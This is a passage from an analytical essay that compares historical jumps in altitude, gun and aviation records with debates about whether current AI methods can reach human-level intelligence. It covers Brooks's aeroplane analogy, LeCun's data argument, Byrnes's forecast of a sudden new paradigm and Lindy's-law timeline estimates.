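The evidence for heights reached before 1918 is weak, especially before 1783. AI Impacts' best candidate for the highest object before balloons is debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280, which it estimates flew 2.5 kilometres up. Kites may have reached one or two kilometres. The balloon jumps of more than a thousand years of progress are therefore measured against a trend based largely on guesses, although AI Impacts says the 1784 jump would still be large if the earlier rate were wrong by a factor of ten. AI Impacts also did not search thoroughly for flights between 1784 and 1803, so some of the second jump may have happened in smaller steps.

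The figure of 227 years for the Paris Gun is also uncertain. AI Impacts found only one earlier gun to compare it with, a German naval gun of 1914, and thinks it could have missed others between 1900 and 1918. If the improvement was spread evenly over the four years between the two guns, each year would still have brought more than fifty years of progress. Balloons are perhaps a bigger worry, because AI Impacts took its balloon flights from a list that may not include every unmanned one, and an unlisted weather balloon that reached 30 kilometres would remove much of the gun's lead. A jump of at least ten years is a much safer claim than one of 227, since AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that it has missed enough to bring the figure below ten.

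In October 1957, a team led by the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and shaped charges, explosives that concentrate their force in one direction, to shoot small pellets into space. At least one pellet, about a centimetre across, apparently escaped the Earth and went into orbit around the Sun. AI Impacts estimates that within a day it was more than six hundred times as far away as any earlier object. That jump equals only 35 years of progress at the earlier rate, because rockets had already steepened the trend until the record was doubling about every four years. If AI Impacts counted the pellet's whole later journey as a single jump, the figure would be 66 years. Nobody tracked the pellets, so these distances are calculations from their speed and direction.

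### The Paris Gun and the V-2

The Paris Gun worked on the same principle as the handgonne. According to *Avoiding the Paris Gun Trap* (Grundhauser, 2020), the arms maker Krupp built it by fitting naval guns with longer, narrower barrels. Fritz Rausenberger, who ran the project, first aimed for a range of 100 kilometres. In February 1917, General Ludendorff asked for 120, because the army was about to pull back its front line. The extra 20 kilometres raised the necessary muzzle speed from 1,500 to 1,610 metres per second, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Porter, 2021).

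Thin air at high altitude helped the shell go so far. *Interweaving the Numerical Kinematic Symmetry Principles in School and Introductory University Physics* (2019) simulates its flight and finds a range of more than 250 kilometres without air and about 130 kilometres with a realistic atmosphere. The range would be far shorter if the air were as dense at every height as it is at the ground. The best launch angle in the simulation was 52.7 degrees, steeper than the 45 degrees taught in school physics, because the shell had to climb above the dense air.

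The V-2 was a German rocket of the Second World War that burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. The German army took up rockets in the 1930s to replace the Paris Gun, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. The table compares the two weapons, with round figures for the V-2's speed, range and warhead.

| | Paris Gun | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 1.61 km/s, at the muzzle | about 1.6 km/s, when the engine stopped |
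| Greatest height | 42.3 km | 174.6 km |
| Range | about 120 km | about 300 km |
| Explosive carried | 7 kg | most of a one-tonne warhead |
| Worn out or used up | barrel, after about 60 shots | entire rocket, every flight |

The two top speeds are almost the same. We can check the V-2's against its height record of 174.6 kilometres. Without air, an object thrown straight up from the ground needs about 1.8 km/s to reach that height. The V-2 needed less because its engine was still running well above the ground, so a top speed of 1.6 or 1.7 km/s is about right.

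The rocket rose four times as high for two other reasons. First, a shell is fastest at the muzzle, where the air is densest, while a rocket picks up speed as the air gets thinner. Second, the rocket was launched at a steeper angle. Without air, a shell fired straight up at 1.61 km/s would reach 132 kilometres, but the Germans had to fire at a lower angle to hit Paris. The V-2 that reached 174.6 kilometres in 1944 took off vertically, and AI Impacts notes that an early V-2 reached what then counted as space because it flew more steeply than intended. A record of top speeds would therefore show almost no jump from the Paris Gun to the V-2.

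The rocket was a far better way of delivering explosives. A gun barrel wore out after 60 shells with 7 kilograms of explosive each, a total of 420 kilograms, which is less than one V-2 carried. *Paris Gun begins bombardment of Paris* puts the life of a barrel slightly higher, at 65 shots. Grundhauser counts 352 shells in the whole bombardment, which carried about 2.5 tonnes, roughly the load of three V-2s. Each shot wore away so much of the barrel that Krupp supplied numbered sets of shells, each shell slightly wider than the one before, and the crew had to fire them in order. Porter says one gun blew up because a shell was too wide.

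It is harder to say which weapon cost more. Porter calls the gun a very expensive propaganda weapon and thinks its resources would have been better spent on ordinary heavy artillery. But Krupp built it from guns meant for warships, so its cost depends on what those were worth to the navy. Every V-2 flight destroyed the rocket's engine, tanks and guidance system, whereas a gun could be rebored and fired again. The gun was probably cheaper per shot, but not necessarily per tonne of explosive.

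If AI Impacts' estimates are right, the Paris Gun made a larger jump than the V-2, 227 years of progress against 120. But rockets had much more room to improve. The V-2 had a single stage and weighed only about three times as much full as empty. Its exhaust speed was about 2 km/s, so the rocket equation gives a gain of about 2.2 km/s, part of which it lost to gravity and air resistance. Engineers could build lighter tanks, find better propellants and stack one rocket on another. Within fifteen years, rockets were launching satellites and could fly between continents. The Paris Gun, by contrast, already needed a brace to keep its barrel from drooping, and each further gain in speed would have been harder than the last.

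### Guns after the rocket

Guns kept improving after the V-2. In the 1960s, the High Altitude Research Project (HARP), run jointly by McGill University and the US Army, fired probes into the upper atmosphere from converted 16-inch naval guns, one of them in Barbados. The probes reached up to 180 kilometres, according to Grundhauser, slightly higher than the V-2 of 1944 and more than four times as high as the Paris Gun. Much of the gain over the Paris Gun came from shooting almost straight up. Ignoring air resistance, a probe fired vertically needs a muzzle speed of about 1.85 km/s to reach 180 kilometres, only 15% more than the Paris Gun's.

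Gilreath and colleagues put HARP's launch costs at a few dollars per kilogram, against $4,000 to $13,000 for carrying a payload to low orbit by rocket, though they warn that the comparison means little because HARP's probes fell straight back down. A gun saves money because its engine and fuel stay on the ground, but the payload has to survive the shot. Some electronics can withstand tens of thousands of times the acceleration of gravity, which no person could survive. HARP's engineers also fired small jet-powered craft from the Barbados gun. In theory these could have travelled more than 3,700 kilometres, but the designs failed at launch.

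Other engineers increased the speed of guns by changing the gas. Sound travels faster in a hot, light gas:

speed of sound = √(γ × gas constant × temperature ÷ molecular weight)

Hydrogen molecules have about a twelfth the mass of the average molecule in the powder gas of the earlier example. At the same temperature, sound travels through hydrogen at about 4.2 km/s instead of 1.1 km/s, and the theoretical maximum speed rises from 9 to about 21 km/s. In the usual light-gas gun, burning powder drives a piston that compresses and heats hydrogen or helium, which then pushes the projectile.

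Seigel writes that after 700 years of guns, the fastest projectile in 1945 travelled at 10,000 feet per second, about 3 km/s. By April 1965, NASA had reached about 11.3 km/s. At the average pace of the previous seven centuries, that gain would have taken nearly 1,900 years. The gain was spread over two decades, so it was not a single jump, and the device was still a tube with expanding gas behind a projectile.

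A gun has slightly exceeded escape speed, but only in a laboratory and with a very light projectile. Gilreath and colleagues plot the mass of projectiles fired from guns against their speed. Mass falls almost exponentially as speed rises, so nobody could send a useful payload to the Moon this way.

Engineers can also avoid the limit by feeding in fresh gas along the barrel, because the limit of 2c/(γ − 1) applies only when all the gas starts at rest in one chamber. In the 1920s, Guido von Pirquet, another member of the German Society for Space Travel, tried to make Verne's moon gun workable by adding firing chambers along its sides. Germany later used the idea for the V-3, a 120-metre gun meant to shell London, but never fired it at the city. Gilreath and colleagues proposed a launcher up to eight kilometres long that would burn hydrogen and oxygen behind the moving projectile.

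### Records, ceilings and forecasts

The altitude record can't show which jumps came from a new principle. The Paris Gun, an extreme version of a very old device, produced a larger jump than the V-2. The V-2 was the first rocket to set the record, but people had been firing rockets for centuries before 1783 without reaching higher than other methods could.

Past increases in range also don't show where the limit lies. In July 1918, while the Paris Gun was still firing, the British artillery officer Major J. Maitland-Addison invited readers to work out how far a shell might fly in 1921, "assuming the rate of increase to be, at least, uniform". Grundhauser gives the longest German range at the start of the war as 21 kilometres. The Paris Gun reached 120 kilometres four years later, an increase of about 25 kilometres a year. At that rate the range would have been nearly 200 kilometres by 1921,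 but no gun of that year came close. Peace and the Treaty of Versailles were a large part of the reason, so the failed extrapolation does not prove that guns were near their limit. The evidence for the limit comes from the physics of expanding gas, just as Tsiolkovsky's equation provided evidence, before any rocket had beaten a gun, that rockets could go much faster. A theory meant to show that AI needs a different kind of technology to go further, as guns did, would also have to rule out a simple change to the existing technology, such as using a different gas in a gun.

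A theory that correctly identifies a limit may still not predict how close engineers will get to it. Seigel, who understood the limits of guns as well as anyone, forecast in 1965, after two decades of large gains, that projectiles would probably reach 60,000 feet per second (about 18 km/s) by 1985. In 1988, Gilreath and colleagues still gave the record for light-gas guns as 12 km/s.

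## Ladders, aeroplanes and Moon rockets: the argument that present AI is the wrong vehicle

Critics of AI have often compared its progress to an attempt to reach the Moon by climbing. In the older versions somebody climbs a tree, a hill or a ladder, and in the most developed version the traveller has an aeroplane. These comparisons combine three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Present methods have a ceiling.
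2. Human-level intelligence lies above that ceiling.
3. A method that could get there is still far away.

### The fallacy of the first step

The argument goes back to machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organised the first international conference on the subject in 1952 and later became one of its best-known critics. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, traces the early hopes to 1946, when computers had proved able to do long calculations quickly and accurately. People had thought such work required human intelligence, so they began to look for other tasks computers might take over.

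Bar-Hillel called this way of thinking the fallacy of the first step. He argued that going from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually much easier than going from doing it badly to doing it well. A program that correctly translates half the sentences in a newspaper may have translated only the easy ones.

Bar-Hillel also had a specific reason to think the rest would be hard. *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959) uses the example "The box was in the pen," about a boy who has been looking for his toy box. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but no grammar or dictionary contains that fact. Macklovitch (1995) explains that the real difficulty for Bar-Hillel was people's ability to infer endless facts of this kind on the spot. Bar-Hillel could imagine a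 machine that made some of these inferences, but not one that made them as spontaneously as a translator does.

Asia Times notes that Bar-Hillel's prediction seemed correct for thirty years. Today's language models routinely handle sentences like his example because they have learned a great deal about boxes and pens from text. He was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world and that the programs of his day couldn't supply it, but wrong to think that no machine could.

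The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the argument to AI as a whole. In *Mind over Machine*, written with his brother Stuart, he compared hopes for intelligent computers to the belief that "someone climbing a tree is making progress toward reaching the moon" (quoted in the mailing-list post *Hubert Lederer Dreyfus and Herbert Paul Grice*). In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits Bar-Hillel with the idea and uses a hill instead of a tree. Climbing a hill doesn't assure the climber of reaching the sky, because the climber may have overlooked a serious problem ahead. Dreyfus adds that AI may be impossible, in which case talk of incremental progress towards it makes no sense.

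A person who climbs a tree gets several metres closer to the Moon, and a chart of the distance would show steady improvement. The chart would be accurate, but it would measure the wrong thing, because climbing a tree is not a route to the Moon.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, had already replied to Dreyfus's early papers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He separates three claims in them: computers have a limit somewhere, AI research has stagnated, and the limit lies only a little beyond what programs can already do. He answers that a limit has no bearing on research unless someone can say where it is. He also denies the stagnation and compares AI with aviation. The pioneers of flight could build and fly a whole aeroplane, but most engineers designing supersonic airliners in the 1960s could do neither. An outsider who counts only finished machines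 will therefore mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. A review of Dreyfus's later book in The New York Review of Books also questioned how much AI researchers' early overconfidence mattered.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work, and ignored the size of computers. Even if every program of the 1960s had failed for lack of capacity, a computer with a million times as much might succeed. Papert made fun of Dreyfus for losing to a chess program while one of his papers was in press.

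Later events partly support both men. Dreyfus's main target was symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to symbols. Today's language models are neural networks and did not grow out of symbolic AI. They needed computers far larger than any that existed in 1968, as Papert's remark about capacity would suggest. But neural networks and symbolic AI both date from the 1950s, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe the attempt to model the brain as symbolic AI's old rival. The better approach therefore already existed in a primitive form when Dreyfus compared symbolic AI to climbing a tree.

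### Brooks's aeroplane

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out the most detailed version of this argument around 2020, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He writes that in surveys about when human-level AI will arrive, his forecast is usually ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person's. He calls his comparison a more sophisticated form of the old story about building longer and longer ladders to the Moon.

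In his account, AI research from 1956 onwards produced the equivalent of balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Around 2010, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) gave AI its first powered aeroplanes, as a light enough engine had done for flying. He compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improvement to an aeroplane will take it there, because the journey needs rockets, which share some technology with aeroplanes but work on different principles.

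Unlike Dreyfus, Brooks does not belittle the present technology. He expects AI to have effects on the same scale as aeroplanes, which transformed war within four decades, changed trade and travel, and had consequences the Wright brothers could not have foreseen. He also expects AI to improve a great deal, as aeroplanes did. Only a daredevil would have flown in an aeroplane of 1910, and no modern engine works like those of 1903. So pointing out that AI is useful or improving quickly does not contradict him.

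Brooks thinks that chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit from a planet with the Earth's density but twice its diameter, where surface gravity would be twice as strong. From a planet of the same density four times as wide as the Earth, he thinks they might never be enough. The rocket equation supports him. The speed of a low orbit grows in proportion to the diameter, from 7.9 km/s on Earth to 15.8 km/s and 31.6 km/s on the two larger planets. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s, about the best for ordinary chemical propellants, and no speed lost to air resistance or gravity, a rocket would have to weigh 6 times as much full as empty to reach orbit from Earth, 33 times as much from the double-sized planet, and 1,100 times as much from the largest.

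Brooks says that nobody knows how deep the gravity well is in AI. Two hundred years ago, no one could have argued convincingly for or against chemical rockets reaching the Moon, because people did not yet know how the energy of chemical reactions compares with the Earth's gravity. Similarly, we don't know what kind of technology human-level intelligence requires, so we can't estimate how hard it will be to build.

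Brooks admits that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works". The analogy may still be right, but the aeroplane only explains his belief and gives no independent evidence for it. Someone who expected AI to reach human level by gradual improvement could have gone through the same history and chosen guns. To count as evidence, the analogy needs a causal relation that carries over from flight to AI. Aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings need air for lift and their engines need its oxygen to burn fuel, and above a certain height there isn't enough air. Brooks doesn't say what deep learning depends on that will run out in the same way.

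### Looking for the ceiling

Yann LeCun suggests data as a candidate. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said in a 2025 podcast quoted by Fortune (2025). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build world models instead. He explained in a lecture covered by Brown University (2026) that a world model predicts the state of the world after an action, so a machine can use it to plan.

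LeCun thinks LLMs have uses. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are becoming really good at writing code. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble asked him whether there is a market for them, and he said yes. Asked whether they will lead to human-level intelligence, he said, "Absolutely no." He has a financial interest in being right, because his company has raised $1.03 billion to build the alternative, and the LLM companies have a financial interest in his being wrong.

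LeCun argues from a comparison of data volumes that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. In a February 2026 speech reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes (100 terabytes). A child takes in roughly as much through the eyes in four years. According to the Chinese news site DoNews, he calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which makes 115 terabytes.

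However, a byte of vision is less informative than a byte of text. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of work. People blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still develop human intelligence. They learn from touch and hearing as well as text, but their example shows that the volume of visual data can't be what matters most.

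The conclusion also covers only text. Developers already train many of their models on images, video and practice tasks too. A language model that also learns from video could be like a gun that uses hydrogen instead of powder gas, which fires faster projectiles but is still a gun.

LeCun's answer, according to Hindustan Times, is that generative methods, which learn to produce the next piece of data, work for language because it consists of separate symbols, but fail on continuous, noisy signals. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and data from industrial sensors. He says this is why we don't have domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere. If he is right, adding video to an LLM will not help much. This is a better argument than the byte count because it identifies a mechanism.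 But his evidence is mainly that machines still can't do what a cat or a ten-year-old can, and we can't tell from present failures which are permanent.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also expects another method to replace LLMs, proposes a different limit. He argued in 2025 that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, which makes them capable quickly but naturally limits them to what humans already know. One objection is that developers now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs and programs, and this requires no human solution to copy. Byrnes does not think such training will be enough either, but he states this as a belief and does not argue for it there.

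The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a milder claim. In 2022, during an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, he wrote *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, and his answer was "Probably so." Alexander wrote in 2026 that Marcus expects the first AGIs to combine insights from deep learning with something else, whereas LeCun thinks they may come from deep learning without LLMs. On either view, engineers would keep much of the present technology.

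The theory of guns gives a maximum speed from two measurable properties of the gas, and none of these arguments gives a comparable limit for AI. Researchers have fitted curves to past results showing how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as it gets more computing power. These curves can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it is, and success at predicting text may be a poor guide to other abilities. The first claim may be true, but for now it rests on informed judgment.

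### Whether the goal lies above it

Even if LLMs have a ceiling, human-level intelligence might lie below it. In Brooks's analogy, this would correspond to a shallower gravity well. On a planet with the Earth's density and a quarter of its diameter, escape speed would be 2.8 km/s. Powder guns would have the same practical limit there as on Earth, about 4 km/s, so, leaving air resistance aside, people could shoot things into space with an ordinary cannon.

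Brooks can correctly reply that wings are different from guns, because a wing cannot work in a vacuum, however small the planet. His argument therefore depends heavily on his choice of vehicle. If LLMs are like wings, they lack something that every route to the goal requires, but if they are like guns, they may or may not be powerful enough. Brooks is sure that they are like wings, but he also says that nobody knows how to build human-level intelligence, which makes it hard to be sure which parts are missing.

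The answer also depends on the goal. LeCun wants machines that understand the physical world as well as people do, and he dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. Byrnes asks whether an AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. An AI could do that without being able to load a dishwasher. If we are worried or excited about AI that can do most office work or scientific research, that is the goal to compare with the ceiling, even if something more like a human mind would still be out of reach.

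A reader commenting under Brooks's essay makes a related objection. There may be many useful machines between present AI and human-level AI, each of which teaches engineers something about the next, whereas the space between the sky and the Moon is mostly empty. The commenter thinks the synthesis of organic molecules is a better comparison. People once believed it required a vital force, but chemists then made more and more complex substances step by step.

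### Whether the replacement is far off

The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in December 1903, and people first landed on the Moon in July 1969, less than 66 years later. Tsiolkovsky also published his rocket equation in 1903. People who watched the first aeroplanes would have been right to say that no aeroplane would ever reach the Moon, but some of them lived to see a rocket take people there.

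If we take Brooks's dates literally, AI reached its equivalent of powered flight around 2010, so its Moon landing would come around 2076. That is 56 years after he wrote, within the range of two to seven decades that he says makes him uneasy. He does not use the analogy to calculate a date, and nobody should, but it gives no support to a wait of several centuries. Nor does it follow that the goal will be out of reach "for a long, long time", as he states, because he does not know how deep the gravity well is and it might be shallow.

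Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, disputes this third claim. He argues that even if LLMs can never become AGI, AGI could still be close enough to worry about, because its distance depends on how soon somebody finds the next method. He compares AI systems to species on an evolutionary tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and LLMs will be. If AGI branches off just before the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs, we need one more advance of about that size, but we need a larger one if it branches off before deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

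To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Suppose we are looking at the interval between two great advances and have no idea how far through it we are. There is then a 25% chance that we are in its last quarter. If so, the nine years since the transformer make up at least three quarters of the interval, the whole is at most twelve years, and at most three are left. In general, if T years have passed since the last advance:

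chance of waiting longer than t years = T ÷ (T + t)

For T = 9 and t = 3 this gives 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an advance within three years. The chance reaches 50% after nine years. For deep learning, with T = 16, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within just over five years. Alexander observes that these periods are about as short as the timelines of people who expect LLMs alone to become AGI.

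The result depends heavily on the starting event. Alexander's list of landmarks includes several other candidates, and the table shows the rule's results for four of them, counting from 2026.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (models that reason in steps), 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
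| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural network, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Someone who thinks AGI needs only a refinement will choose the first row, and someone who thinks neural networks were the wrong approach will choose the last or an even earlier event. The formula converts an opinion about how different AGI must be into a number of years, but it doesn't test that opinion. It would also have produced odd results in the past. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given a 25% chance of an equally important advance within four months.

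The law also has more than one version. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines it by the average, with something's expected remaining lifetime proportional to its age. If the average remaining wait equals the nine years already past, the chance of waiting longer than t becomes (T ÷ (T + t))², and the chance of an advance within three years rises from 25% to 44%. In Alexander's version, nine years is the median remaining wait, and the average is infinite because of the small chance of enormously long waits.

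*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the rule for ignoring what else we know about its subject. In 1993, when the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, the rule gave it a 20% chance of lasting at least another 492 years. If we assume instead that journals close at a constant rate and last about sixty years on average, the chance is about 0.03%. For AI, suppose that advances as large as the transformer arrive at random, once every 25 years on average. The chance of one in the next three years would then be 11%, no matter how long ago the last one came. Alexander's 25% is a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows only the date of the last advance, but people who study AI know more.

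He thinks the true wait is probably shorter than the rule suggests, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI may soon help them. But his estimate is for the next advance as large as the transformer, and that advance might not lead to AGI either. If AGI needs two or three such advances, the wait for AGI is longer.

An invention can also take a long time to become useful. Neural networks existed for more than half a century before they dominated AI. Alexander replies that ChatGPT came only five years after the transformer, and that companies spent most of that time building larger systems. The data centres now exist, so a company could quickly test a new method on a large scale.

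He goes further and suggests that if LLMs stop improving, the leading companies will spend a few confused months testing ideas they already have, and progress will then continue from the same point at the same rate. The history of altitude records gives some reason to doubt this, because 24 years passed between the Paris Gun's record and the V-2's, although the rocket equation already existed. Peace and a lack of money explain some of that delay, and AI companies have plenty of money, but a new method still may not be ready when the old one stops improving.

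### A replacement that comes suddenly

Many people find Brooks's argument reassuring, but Byrnes starts from a similar belief and is alarmed. He doesn't think LLMs will ever be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at essentially everything. He expects a different kind of AI to become superintelligent, probably in 5 to 25 years, and to surprise nearly everyone when it does.

His main evidence is the human brain. He thinks that human intelligence comes largely from a single learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The algorithm can't be extremely complicated, because humans have only about 25,000 genes, which must also encode the rest of the body. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with a brain design that has evolved little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Neuroscientists don't know how the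 algorithm works, but its existence proves that some method can produce human-level intelligence, whereas Verne's readers had no such proof that anything could travel to the Moon.

Byrnes guesses that once researchers have a version that does something impressive, they will need at most 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, puts the equivalent work at millions of person-years. He thinks the step to superintelligence might take two years or almost no time, and that the training might need no more than one gaming graphics card.

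Byrnes expects this speed because of how he thinks such an AI would learn. An LLM is useful early because it copies people who already understand things. A system that learns as the brain does would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself and, unlike the early gun, would do nothing impressive until it was almost finished. Byrnes can't think of any obstacle that would stop it just above the human level without having stopped it earlier. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to make AlphaZero as good as a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better.

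Byrnes concedes that the historical record is mostly evidence against his view, because very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first two are not very similar to superintelligence. Chain reactions had to wait for advances in nuclear physics, and he argues that a missing piece of understanding could be holding back the next kind of AI in the same way.

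Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker version of any new method will come first. Engineers could combine it with LLMs and run it in large data centres long before it was efficient enough for a gaming computer. He expects that someone will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a graphics card. He adds that a simple idea can still take a long time to develop. One could explain the core of a modern LLM in a thirty-page guide, but it took many years to develop.

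Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small changes, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were useful separately. Someone else replied that people copying the brain needn't get something useful at each step. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

Cheaper computing makes Byrnes's timing more plausible. One commenter estimated that about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030, which would let many more groups experiment on that scale. Another commenter found the timing less plausible because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. If LLMs fail, this commenter saw no good reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years.

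Byrnes also compared LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. He compared the new method he expects to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt noted that the best of the earlier programs were not much worse than people. By that comparison, LLMs would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast amounts of computing power. Greenblatt thought this was very different from the sudden arrival Byrnes expects.

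## Aeroplanes and missiles across the Atlantic: steady progress and sudden records

Rodney Brooks describes the aeroplane as a machine that no amount of improvement will take to the Moon. Others in debates about AI cite it as a technology that arrived suddenly, and they may mean either of two events. In December 1903 the Wright brothers made the first powered flight, less than five years after they took up the problem. Very few people were working on flight, and two of them could make several breakthroughs in a row. In 1919 an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping, about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years, but this had not affected the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until that flight.

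### Two brothers and a wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio. They drew on a few earlier pioneers, especially Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who glided up to about 250 metres and died after a crash in 1896. Lilienthal steered by swinging his body to shift his weight. The brothers wanted a method that would also work on a heavier machine, and they took the problem in stages:

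1. In 1899 they built a kite with wings that they could twist from the ground. Twisting raises the lift on one side and lowers it on the other, so the craft tilts, much as a bicycle leans into a turn.
2. In 1900 and 1901 they tested two gliders near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Both gave much less lift than the published figures had led them to expect.
3. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end, and measured the lift and drag of some 200 small model wings.
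4. They used these measurements to design the glider of 1902. It flew well, and once they had given it a movable rudder the pilot could turn safely.
5. For the powered machine they needed a light engine, and no manufacturer would supply one. Their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built it in about six weeks, while the brothers designed propellers that worked as rotating wings.

On 17 December 1903 the Flyer made four flights. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 260 metres, hardly farther than Lilienthal's best glide, so a record of distance flown would show almost no jump that year. But Lilienthal glided down from hills, whereas the Flyer took off from level ground and stayed up under its own power. A record of powered flights would therefore go from nothing to something, which is the kind of change AI Impacts leaves out of its survey.

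In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Martin says that only a very small fraction of human research effort went into flight, so a few people could get far ahead of everyone else. The Wrights paid for their work with profits from their bicycle shop. Their best-funded rival, Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department, and his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Flyer flew.

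Martin's second reason for the suddenness is that, apart from gliders, there were few steps between being unable to fly and being able to. He still attributes most of the jump to low effort, which he argues would not be a factor for AI. People who expect AGI usually expect it to be hugely valuable, so if there is a way to build and sell a slightly worse version sooner, somebody will probably find it.

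This argument depends on where the effort goes. In 1903 people spent a great deal on ships and railways, and a fair amount on balloons and airships, but almost none of that money helped anyone build a wing. Yudkowsky made this comparison in 2021 and argued that AI research could attract a trillion dollars and the decisive system could still be an odd prototype from outside the mainstream. Martin's reasoning works well if AGI comes from a method that the large companies are already improving. If it comes from a neglected method, as Byrnes expects, the total budget for AI is a poor guide to how many people are working on that method.

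### The crossing of 1919

Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks the fastest craft that could have carried a weapon across the ocean, whether or not it did. Until the 1950s, this record matched the passenger record. The table lists every jump of at least ten years' progress that AI Impacts found between 1841 and 1957.

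| Year | Craft | Speed (knots) | Jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | Liner *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the jump of 1919 as a threshold effect. The Wright Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour (26 knots), roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But the first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes a range of about 1,600 miles.

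Between 1903 and 1919, the speed of aeroplanes rose by about 9% a year on average, from 26 to 106 knots. These gains did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic while aeroplanes lacked the range to get across. Once they could fly far enough, sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record in one day. If range had improved sooner and an aeroplane had crossed at 50 knots, its lead over the liners would have been less than a third as large.

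The First World War probably affected the size of the jump as well. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the flight but suspended it during the war, while governments paid for better aircraft. When the war ended, several teams prepared at once to attempt the flight in these improved aircraft. A successful flight in 1915 or 1916 would probably have been slower.

The jump is hard to dispute, but the figure of 351 years is less certain. A straight line through two liner records, 18.6 knots in 1884 and about 26 in 1909, rises by 0.3 knots a year and puts the flight about 260 years ahead of the trend. An exponential curve through the same points puts it about 94 years ahead, just below the hundred years that AI Impacts requires for a large jump.

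The flight also did little at first for people who wanted to cross the ocean. It carried two men, and regular passenger service by aeroplane began only in 1939. The lasting change was that the speed record grew faster. From 1919 to 1938 it rose by about 3.6 knots a year, more than ten times as fast as when liners held it. The later aeroplanes in the table made fairly modest jumps.

Martin's low-effort explanation does not fit 1919, because aviation was no longer a neglected field. Governments had just spent four years buying aircraft by the tens of thousands. Heavy spending makes it less likely that two people will leap ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't prevent threshold effects. It may even enlarge them, by speeding up progress that the record doesn't yet reflect.

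### A missile that had to break the record

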